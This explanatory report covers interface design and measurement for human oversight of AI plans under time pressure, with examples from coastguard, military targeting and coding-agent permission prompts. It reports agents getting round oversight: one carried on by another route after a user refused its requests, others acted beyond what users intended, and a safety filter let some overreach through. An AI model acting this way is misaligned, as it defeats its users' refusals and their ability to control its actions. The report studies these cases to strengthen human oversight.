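# Designing interfaces that summarise AI plans, uncertainty and risk for operators with little time

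## The operator's task and how good judgement is measured

An oversight interface is the set of displays and controls a person uses to judge what an automated system proposes to do, or is already doing, and to step in if necessary. Pilots, power station crews and factory operators have worked with such interfaces for decades. An AI planning system can now produce or revise a plan in seconds, and an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools or machines) can start on it immediately. The person who has to approve, change or stop the plan reads no faster than before, so the practical question is how far a better display can make up for the difference in speed.

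Suppose a coastguard station has to search a stretch of water. Planning software compares two uncrewed vehicles, one in the air and one on the surface, and recommends the aerial one. The duty officer sees the recommendation, a map and some figures for fuel and travel time, and has less than half a minute to accept the plan or send the other vehicle. The software is usually right, but it sometimes leaves out the wind, and then only the officer can catch the mistake.

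The officer in this case is the operator, who must accept, change, reject or stop what an automated system proposes or does. The plan is the proposed sequence of actions and its expected outcome. The time budget runs from when the plan appears on the screen until the decision no longer matters.

### Supervisory control and situation awareness

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets the goals, a machine does the moment-to-moment work, and the person follows its progress and intervenes when something goes wrong. Systems differ in how much the person decides. The coastguard officer approves each plan before anything moves. In another design, the vehicle would launch by itself while the officer watched and could stop it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI in military command, uses the phrase "on-the-loop control" for work with systems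 this automated. Or the officer could set limits beforehand, such as a zone that no vehicle may enter and a maximum amount of fuel, and let the software act freely within them.

The effect of time pressure depends on the arrangement. Hesitation delays the search if the officer must approve every plan, but lets a bad plan go ahead if the vehicle launches by default. Setting limits in advance removes the time pressure, but the officer then has to foresee what could go wrong, perhaps weeks ahead.

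In all of these roles the operator needs situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The officer perceives a wind symbol on the aerial vehicle's path, understands that a headwind burns fuel, and anticipates that the vehicle will turn back before it has covered the area. An officer who sees the symbol but never connects it with fuel will accept the bad plan, even with every relevant fact in view. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments from safety-critical work, applies the same levels to the machine's performance, which the operator must also perceive, understand and anticipate in order to know when to overrule the machine.

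### An old problem

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this difficulty in process plants and flight decks long before today's AI. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which mostly means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. But operators' skills and their knowledge of how the plant behaves fade without use. Operators also need time to build up a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system hasn't had that time, and so acts on minimum information.

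Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for at most about half an hour on a source where little happened. She argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More reliable automation therefore leaves its supervisor less prepared, a problem that later researchers call the automation conundrum, as van de Merwe and colleagues report. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

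Part of Bainbridge's argument applies directly to fast planners. When the rules for a decision can be fully specified, a computer applies them faster than a person can, and to more variables at once. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, whatever the display shows, and can only judge at a higher level whether the result looks acceptable. If someone insists that the operator check the details, Bainbridge wrote, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

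Her paper is an argument based on plant experience and a handful of earlier studies, not an experiment. It also doesn't rule out that an operator could catch some errors without repeating the whole calculation, as when an officer notices the wind that the coastguard software overlooked. Still, nearly forty years later, the National Academies reviewed three decades of research and came to much the same view of the monitoring problem. They added that the AI's accuracy affects people's own judgement, so people should not be treated as independent judges of its recommendations.

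Part of that dependence is called automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard definition, using the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The officer who thinks "it's usually right" and clicks accept shows this bias. The habit is hard to train away because it saves effort and mostly works.

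People also reject correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people's own answers differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. These figures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. They also describe people who already had their own answer, which an operator who sees the problem and the recommendation together, under time pressure, may not have. Still, the figures show that designers need to measure how often operators reject good plans, as well as how often they accept bad ones.

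### The vehicle-selection task

Counting both kinds of error requires knowing which plans were bad. This often stays unclear in real operations, so much of the evidence comes from a laboratory task similar to the coastguard case. In one version, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions. The vehicles could be aerial, ground or surface craft. Each had scores for travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover it, and lower was better on all three.

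The weights of these scores varied between missions. A split of 80%, 10% and 10% made the decision easy because only one score mattered much, while with 45%, 45% and 10% the participant had to weigh two. Four symbols on the map stood for conditions such as rain. One to three of them lay on a vehicle's path and changed its scores, and the participant had to ignore the others.

A decision aid called the Recommender labelled its choice Plan A and the alternative Plan B. It was right on 75% of missions, and participants knew from their training that it was only reasonably reliable. When it was wrong, it had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. Participants had at most 25 seconds to choose, and failing to answer counted as a wrong answer. They received feedback after each mission. To catch participants who rejected a plan at the first sign of a flaw, the researchers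 had the Recommender make an error too small to change the outcome in 10% of the missions where Plan A was right. Participants therefore had to judge whether an error mattered as well as notice it.

Related experiments vary the set-up. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the Recommender was right 80% of the time and people had 24 or 30 seconds. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* changed how often the advice was right. Most of this work compares displays that show more or less of the Recommender's reasoning.

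Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the task lacks the complexity and competing duties of real vehicle control, and that their novices were still improving when the experiment ended. Another limit matters more for Bainbridge's problem. Only 75% of the plans were correct, which gave the researchers enough wrong plans to analyse. But participants who see one wrong plan in every four, and learn of it seconds later, have good reason to stay alert. An operator whose system fails once in a thousand plans has less reason to, so results from this task probably overstate how well people would do in that situation.

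### Four measures

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is a good plan. The basic measures are two proportions:

- Hit rate, H = correct recommendations accepted ÷ all correct recommendations
- Correct rejection rate, CR = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

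The share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts is then F = 1 − CR. Textbooks call F the false-alarm rate, which can be confusing in this field because it also deals with actual alarms that go off when nothing is wrong.

Two further measures combine H and F:

- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the model behind the formulas, each plan leaves the operator with an impression of how good it is. Good plans make a better impression on average than bad ones, but the two groups of impressions overlap and have the same spread. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The operator accepts every plan whose impression lies above some cut-off, and c is the position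 of that cut-off. It is 0 when the cut-off lies midway between the averages, negative when the operator leans towards accepting, and positive when the operator leans towards rejecting.

Take a hit rate of 0.91 and a correct rejection rate of 0.73, average figures from one of the displays that Tatasciore and colleagues tested. Out of 100 missions with 75 good recommendations, they give roughly these counts:

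| | Recommendation right (75) | Recommendation wrong (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 68 | 7 |
| Operator rejects | 7 | 18 |

F is 0.27. Since z(0.91) = 1.34 and z(0.27) = −0.61, d′ comes to 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95, and c to −½ (1.34 − 0.61), or about −0.36. This operator separates good plans from bad ones fairly well and leans somewhat towards yes. (The published averages for d′ are a little higher, 2.13 to 2.18, apparently because the researchers computed it for each participant before averaging.)

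An operator who accepts every plan gets 75 of the same 100 missions right, against 86 or 87 for the careful operator. Accuracy alone therefore shows a gap of under twelve points between someone who evaluates the plans and someone who may not even read them. The difference is clear from the four measures. The operator who accepts everything has a hit rate of 1 and a correct rejection rate of 0, so H and F are equal and sensitivity is zero. Because z(1) is infinite, researchers calculating d′ from data replace a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. With 75 good plans and 25 bad ones, this substitution gives the same operator a d′ of about 0.4, but only because the counts are unequal.

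A lean towards accepting is not a fault in itself. The cut-off that serves best depends on how often the system is wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs:

best c = ln(β) ÷ d′, where β = (share of wrong plans ÷ share of right plans) × (cost of accepting a wrong plan ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

If the system is 75% reliable and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is one third. At a d′ of 1.95, the best c is then about −0.56, which means accepting plans more readily than the operator in the example does. If accepting a bad plan is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best c is 0.

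If reliability rises to 95%, an operator who still accepts 91% of good plans and rejects 73% of bad ones gets about 90% of decisions right, which is worse than the 95% from accepting every plan. When both kinds of error count equally, the best cut-off c is about −1.5, and an operator who uses it catches only about 30% of bad plans. Bainbridge attributed poor monitoring of reliable systems to fading skill and attention, but these figures suggest that even a fully attentive operator would accept most bad plans if rewarded for accuracy alone. That would change only if accepting a bad plan carried a heavy penalty.

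An interface can also change how people make decisions without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′, which measures how well people tell the two cases apart, differed significantly between the designs. But c, the cut-off for saying yes, was 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation than for people who had no help, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation with signs of uncertainty. It was roughly the same as without help for people who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Because a hit in this study means spotting a theme, a lower c means people needed less evidence to say the theme was present. It does not directly measure how much people followed the AI,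 and word puzzles are quite different from operational plans.

Definitions vary in this literature, which can reverse the meaning of a result. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of language models as overseers, counts rejecting an error as a hit. Under the convention used for the vehicles, its hit rate becomes the correct rejection rate, 1 minus its false-alarm rate becomes the hit rate, d′ stays the same and c changes sign. The study mentions a hit rate of 99% with a false-alarm rate of 58%, so that overseer rejects 99% of bad plans but accepts only 42% of good ones. Its d′ is about 2.1, slightly better than that of the operator in the worked example, and its c is about +1.3 after conversion. On the vehicle task it would get 56% of missions right, well below the sleeper.

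### What counts as being engaged

Laws and guidelines call for "effective" or "meaningful" human oversight but don't specify how to recognise it. Under a working definition based on the measures in this section, an operator is meaningfully engaged if they reject bad plans clearly more often than good ones, do so within the time available, and have the power to act on the rejection.

The operator in the worked example passes the first test, rejecting 73% of bad plans and 9% of good ones. The sleeper fails because they reject no plans at all. The test includes the word "clearly" because there are few bad plans, so a small difference in rejection rates may be due to chance, as when someone rejects 5 of 25 bad plans and 7 of 75 good ones. The suspicious overseer with the 99% also passes, because the test only measures whether an operator can tell good plans from bad ones. It doesn't measure whether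 their cut-off for rejecting plans is sensible.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight: the person takes over when the system fails, the person detects its errors, or, most demanding, the two achieve synergy, doing better together than either would alone. The working meaning of good judgement corresponds to the second, error detection. The worked example would just about reach synergy, at 86 or 87% against 75% for the Recommender and 82 to 84% for the students' unaided practice runs, though the students did those runs at the very start, before they had gained much skill.

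Operators' judgement has to be measured under a time limit because a correct rejection has the same effect as an acceptance if it arrives after the vehicle has launched and nobody can recall it. The vehicle experiments therefore score a missing answer as an error. For the same reason, a d′ measured without a time limit is weak evidence of how an operator with 25 seconds will perform.

None of the four measures can show whether the operator has the power to act, because the reject button always works in the laboratory. Sterz and colleagues list this causal power as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions and fitting intentions. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions by default. Gaube and colleagues call the result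 an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. An assessor therefore has to check this condition outside the experiment, by rejecting a plan on the live system and seeing whether the vehicle stays where it is.

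## How much time the operator has

For a single plan, the situation determines how long the operator has. The coastguard officer, for example, has until the vehicle launches, or until it has gone too far to call back. When plans arrive one after another, the officer may run out of attention well before any one deadline. A designer has to calculate both limits before deciding what to put on the screen.

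### The time-budget calculation

Besides the deadline, the calculation needs the number of decisions that arrive per hour, the number of people reviewing them at the same time, and the average review time in seconds.

- Seconds available per decision = 3,600 × reviewers ÷ decisions per hour
- Load = seconds per review ÷ seconds available per decision

Suppose the coastguard's planning software now serves a whole coast and sends one officer 96 plans an hour, which leaves 37.5 seconds for each. If a proper review takes 30 seconds, the load is 80%. The review time should come from timing duty officers on real plans, because the designer who built the screen will read it faster than they do. For an agent that asks permission before it acts, it should come from timing the people who approve its requests.

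Above a load of 100%, the backlog grows for as long as the rate lasts. At 150 plans an hour the officer finishes 120 and falls behind by 30 every hour. Delays start well below that point, though, because plans don't arrive evenly spaced. Two emergencies can begin in the same minute, and the officer can't use the idle minutes before them to get ahead. The simplest queueing model for one reviewer assumes that plans arrive independently of each other and that review times vary widely around their average. It gives these two results:

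- Average wait before review = seconds per review × load ÷ (1 − load)
- Share of decisions that come too late = e^(−time budget × (1 − load) ÷ seconds per review)

The table applies them to an officer who needs 30 seconds per review, with decisions that stop mattering five minutes after the plan appears.

| Plans per hour | Load | Average wait before review | Decisions that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
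| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds | under 1% |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 108 | 90% | 4½ minutes | 37% |
| 114 | 95% | 9½ minutes | 61% |

Between the second row and the last, demand grows by 19% and the share of late decisions more than quadruples. Real control rooms will differ from the model. Waits would be half as long if every review took exactly 30 seconds, but longer if plans came in bursts, as they would when a storm puts several boats in trouble. Two officers who share a queue of 216 plans an hour, again at 90% load, start each review after about two minutes on average, compared with four and a half minutes if they keep separate queues.

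An officer can also shorten the queue by working faster. At 108 plans an hour, cutting the average review from 30 seconds to 20 reduces the load to 60% and the average wait to 30 seconds. A manager who watched only the queue would see a large improvement, even though plans now get a third less attention on average. The control room's log should therefore include how long each review took.

Software agents can create far more work for operators than a coastline does. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent on a platform of that size asked a person for approval once an hour, and each approval took 30 seconds, the requests would fully occupy 250 reviewers. Keeping reviewers busy only 80% of the time would take 313. Few organisations would employ that many, so most of these actions would have to go ahead without individual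 approval.

### Targets in the Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents potential targets to planners and commanders. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson put the system's output at around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

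One review point working around the clock has 86,400 seconds a day. That would have allowed 86 seconds per target before the change and 17 seconds after it. Restoring the 86 seconds would take five review points. Giving every target five minutes would take 18, or 22 if each were busy 80% of the time.

The faster work that Manson described belongs to the "find and fix" steps, which come before anyone authorises a strike. Far fewer targets reach the end of the process. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The 38-day total averages about 340 a day, or roughly four minutes per target if they all passed through a single review point. There were surely more review points than that, and staff can examine a fixed building months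 before a war. Dividing targets across the 86,400 seconds in a day shows how fast the demand for review grew, but not how long anyone looked at a particular target.

Manson also described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, though he could see little of why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and it doesn't show how many of those suggestions were wrong or what checks came later. But an assessor couldn't tell from his clicks alone whether he was judging the targets or just passing them on.

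Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported for CNN that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered such concerns by telling senators that "humans make decisions". Lyngaas added that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that AI helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Both officials can be right, because a person can make every decision without having time to check any of them. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

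### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN-backed mission reported 157 deaths and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The most detailed account comes from officials who described the inquiry anonymously to Bloomberg, and other outlets have summarised what they said.

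According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the error began years earlier. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US intelligence databases still listed it as military. Satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

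Officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In previous conflicts, staff took hours to prepare proposed target lists, which included assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. With Maven, they did much of this work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

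Some Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on the software for a check that nobody had assigned to it. An interface can easily prevent this misunderstanding by listing which checks the software ran and which it didn't.

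It is unclear how much AI contributed to the strike. US commanders have said publicly that they used AI in the campaign, but the claim that overreliance on Maven contributed to this strike rests on the anonymous officials. It is less clear whether Maven suggested the school as a target. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that it did. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a former senior defence official had earlier cautioned the Washington Post against assuming this, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years. The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, and retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision.

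A few extra seconds to read the same database entry would probably have changed little, because the entry described a military site. The reviewer needed time to open the images or find the analyst's note, and a reason to do so.

### What time pressure does to judgement

Experiments can separate the effect of a time limit from the effects of old data and staff cuts. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people doing the vehicle-selection task either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The researchers also varied transparency, which is how much the interface showed about what the system was doing, why, and what it predicted would happen. More transparency improved accuracy, and people rated the system as more trustworthy and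 easier to use, but it didn't reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

A better display therefore made people more accurate, but they still did worse when they had less time. A designer who adds explanations and halves the time budget can't assume that the explanations will make up for the lost time. The 17 seconds in the Maven calculation fall between the experiment's two time limits, and judging a target requires much more than choosing between two vehicles.

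*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews earlier research on how time pressure changes decisions. Attention narrows to the most conspicuous cues, and people combine information less systematically. In models where a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, time pressure can lower the threshold, so the decision comes sooner and rests on less evidence. Stress can also strengthen commitment to a first choice. If a screen opens with a large "Plan A recommended", the machine's recommendation is likely to be both the most conspicuous cue and the first choice. Neerincx and colleagues add that experts often develop shortcuts that work well under pressure, so results from novices may overstate how much time pressure harms experienced operators' decisions.

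*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a more widely cited study from the Wharton School, tested a 30-second limit on people who could consult a chatbot. Its 485 participants, most of them online and the rest in a university laboratory, answered seven short reasoning problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. The chatbot was available on six of the problems and gave, at random, either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short explanation. A 30-second countdown ran on each problem for 228 participants, and the other 257 had no limit. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

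| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers with the AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit lowered people's accuracy by 13 percentage points with the AI available and by 14 without it. Under the limit, people followed right advice less often and wrong advice no more often, though the limit's effects on following right and wrong advice didn't differ reliably (p = 0.10). If following an answer counts as accepting a recommendation, the hit rate fell from 80% to 67%, while the correct rejection rate barely changed, from 25% to 28%. Sensitivity calculated from these group averages is about 0.2 without the limit and −0.1 with it, so people who consulted the assistant could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong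 ones in either case.

Gupta, writing about military AI, gives the popular version of the result, which is that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. That figure comes from a separate analysis in which Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments and looked only at cases where someone consulted the AI and it was wrong. They compared how often people adopted the wrong answer with how often they overrode it and answered correctly. The time limit multiplied the odds of adopting the wrong answer by 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a nearly tenfold increase.

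Under the time limit, people overrode the AI and answered correctly in 6.2% of these cases, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit. In another 13.8%, about 8 points more than without the limit, they didn't adopt the AI's answer but still got the problem wrong. Most of the lost correct answers therefore came from people who resisted the AI's answer but didn't find the right one in time. This suggests that operators should be able to reject or pause a plan without immediately supplying a better one.

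The puzzles were designed to mislead, and the AI's wrong answer was always the one people were already inclined to give. An operator who knows the coast may find a bad search plan easier to spot. The puzzles also didn't depend on facts that change, and participants could in principle solve every one by thinking. One possible countermeasure is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice, but *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) points out that this takes time too.

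### Which part of a review a display can shorten

Suppose the coastguard officer needs 60 seconds to review a plan properly: 10 to find the wind and fuel figures, 15 to read them, 15 to work out whether the vehicle will have to turn back, and 20 to weigh what a delay would mean for the people in the water. A perfect display could put the relevant figures side by side and combine them into "returns after 40% of the search area". This would remove the first 40 seconds and leave 20, so the officer could review three times as many plans.

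Suppose the wind figure is six hours old and the officer has to phone a lighthouse, which takes two minutes. The review now takes 180 seconds. The perfect display still saves 40 seconds, so the officer can review less than a third more plans than without it. In general, if demand grows fivefold, as it did in Manson's account of Maven, a display can let operators keep up only if the work it can't shorten takes no more than a fifth of the original review time.

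Good evidence supports the savings in searching, reading and combining. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, another study with uncrewed vehicles, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people decided faster and more accurately when the system recommended a vehicle. People also decided faster with a high level of additional information than with a medium level, so more information on the screen doesn't necessarily slow them down. The additional information improved decisions only when the system also made a recommendation. The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues also found that transparency led to faster correct decisions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed.

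The same meta-analysis found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, so some of the speed could come from checking less. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy improved too. A bigger limitation is that the vehicle task puts every fact participants need on the screen, so they never have to phone anyone or order a new satellite image. These experiments therefore measure only the part of a review that a display can shorten, and they probably overstate how much time it would save an operator who has to look elsewhere for information.

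Military examples show similar savings on a larger scale. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems and that Maven now handles this work in one, Lyngaas reports. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A pilot who gets a warning half an hour earlier has half an hour more to act on it, whereas a faster stream of proposals leaves an operator less time for each one.

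Outside evidence is harder to speed up, although some of it is already on file. The analyst's note about Minab was in a separate database, and a link between the two databases could have shown it to a reviewer in seconds if someone had built the link before the war. If nobody has looked at a site recently, the display can show the date of the last look, so the operator can see in a second that recent evidence is missing. Getting that evidence still takes as long as a satellite pass or a phone call.

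The operator also needs time to weigh consequences, and the display can't save that time. It can estimate how many people are near a target or how long someone can survive in cold water, but the operator still has to decide how much risk to accept. Lyngaas reports experts' view that people should never hand over judgements about acceptable civilian harm. Even when commanders have set limits in advance, someone has to recognise when a case doesn't fit them.

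If getting the missing evidence takes longer than the operator has, they can only stop the plan or approve it unchecked. If the coastguard vehicle launches by default after 25 seconds, a two-minute call to the lighthouse is useless unless the officer can hold the launch while making it.

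## Choosing which decisions reach the operator

Before a plan appears on the screen, the designer has decided whether the software waits for an answer, goes ahead without one or never asks. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this delegated authority. It ranges from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly. Five arrangements are common, and each usually takes less of the operator's time than the one before it.

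### Five ways to share a decision

Approving every action takes the most time. The agent stops before each step and can't continue until the operator answers, which requires knowing what the step does and whether the task calls for it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, one of whom complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. At that rate, a person who takes nine seconds to answer each request spends 90% of their time answering. This mode fails because people stop reading the requests they approve.

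An operator who approves the whole plan makes one decision, before the agent starts. They need to know the goal, the expected outcome and which steps could do harm. If nobody answers, the agent doesn't start. The approval loses its value if the agent then revises the plan, which it can do in seconds. Checkpoints along the way reduce this risk, and Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred them to a single confirmation at the end.

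With approval of exceptions, fixed rules or a second model let routine actions through, and only unusual or risky ones reach a person. The operator then needs to know why the action was sent to them and what the agent was doing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a filter for the company's programming agent. When the filter blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user, or ends the run if it has no way to ask anyone.

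A filter can save reviewers a great deal of work. Reviewing every request from the 30,000 agents in the time-budget example would take 250 people. If only 0.4% of the requests reached a person, roughly the share of harmless actions that Anthropic's filter blocks, one reviewer could only just keep up. But nobody reviews what the filter lets through. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the filter let 17% through.

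With a veto that expires, the system announces an action and carries it out when a countdown ends, unless the operator stops it. The operator needs a reason only to object, but has to find it before the countdown ends. Silence counts as consent, so the log looks the same whether the operator checked the plan or was out of the room. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

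Limits set in advance take none of the operator's time when the agent acts, because the agent works within them and stops when it reaches them. But the operator has to foresee the situations the agent will meet, and the limits fail in cases that nobody foresaw. An agent can also respect the limits and still do more than the person intended. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well.

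### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

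Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice harmful commands. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the testers approved 97% of harmless prompts, as users generally do, they rejected dangerous commands more often than harmless ones (13.6% versus 3%), which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8.

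Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. However, Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code. The planted commands were also obvious, whereas the 17% miss rate comes from actions that agents had really attempted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

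Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command, though many of these rejections may be requests for a different approach and have nothing to do with safety.

People describe their own habits more favourably than measurements suggest. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions on permissions. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions and 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. These volunteers were not the people in Anthropic's study, but the contrast between their answers and a 13.6% detection rate is a reason to measure attention rather than ask about it.

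About 77% of survey respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, so many already treat some requests as exceptions. In the interviews, one practitioner described refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose whether a refusal forbids one action or every way of reaching the same result.

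### When people write the rules themselves

If approval prompts wear people out, people could instead decide in advance which kinds of action to permit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

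One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the group to decide, including all seven that overreached. The third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

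| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with the filter (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups.

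The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that came back. Another 15 overreaching actions ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. Every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked no legitimate actions, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and people setting limits in advance usually have the same problem.

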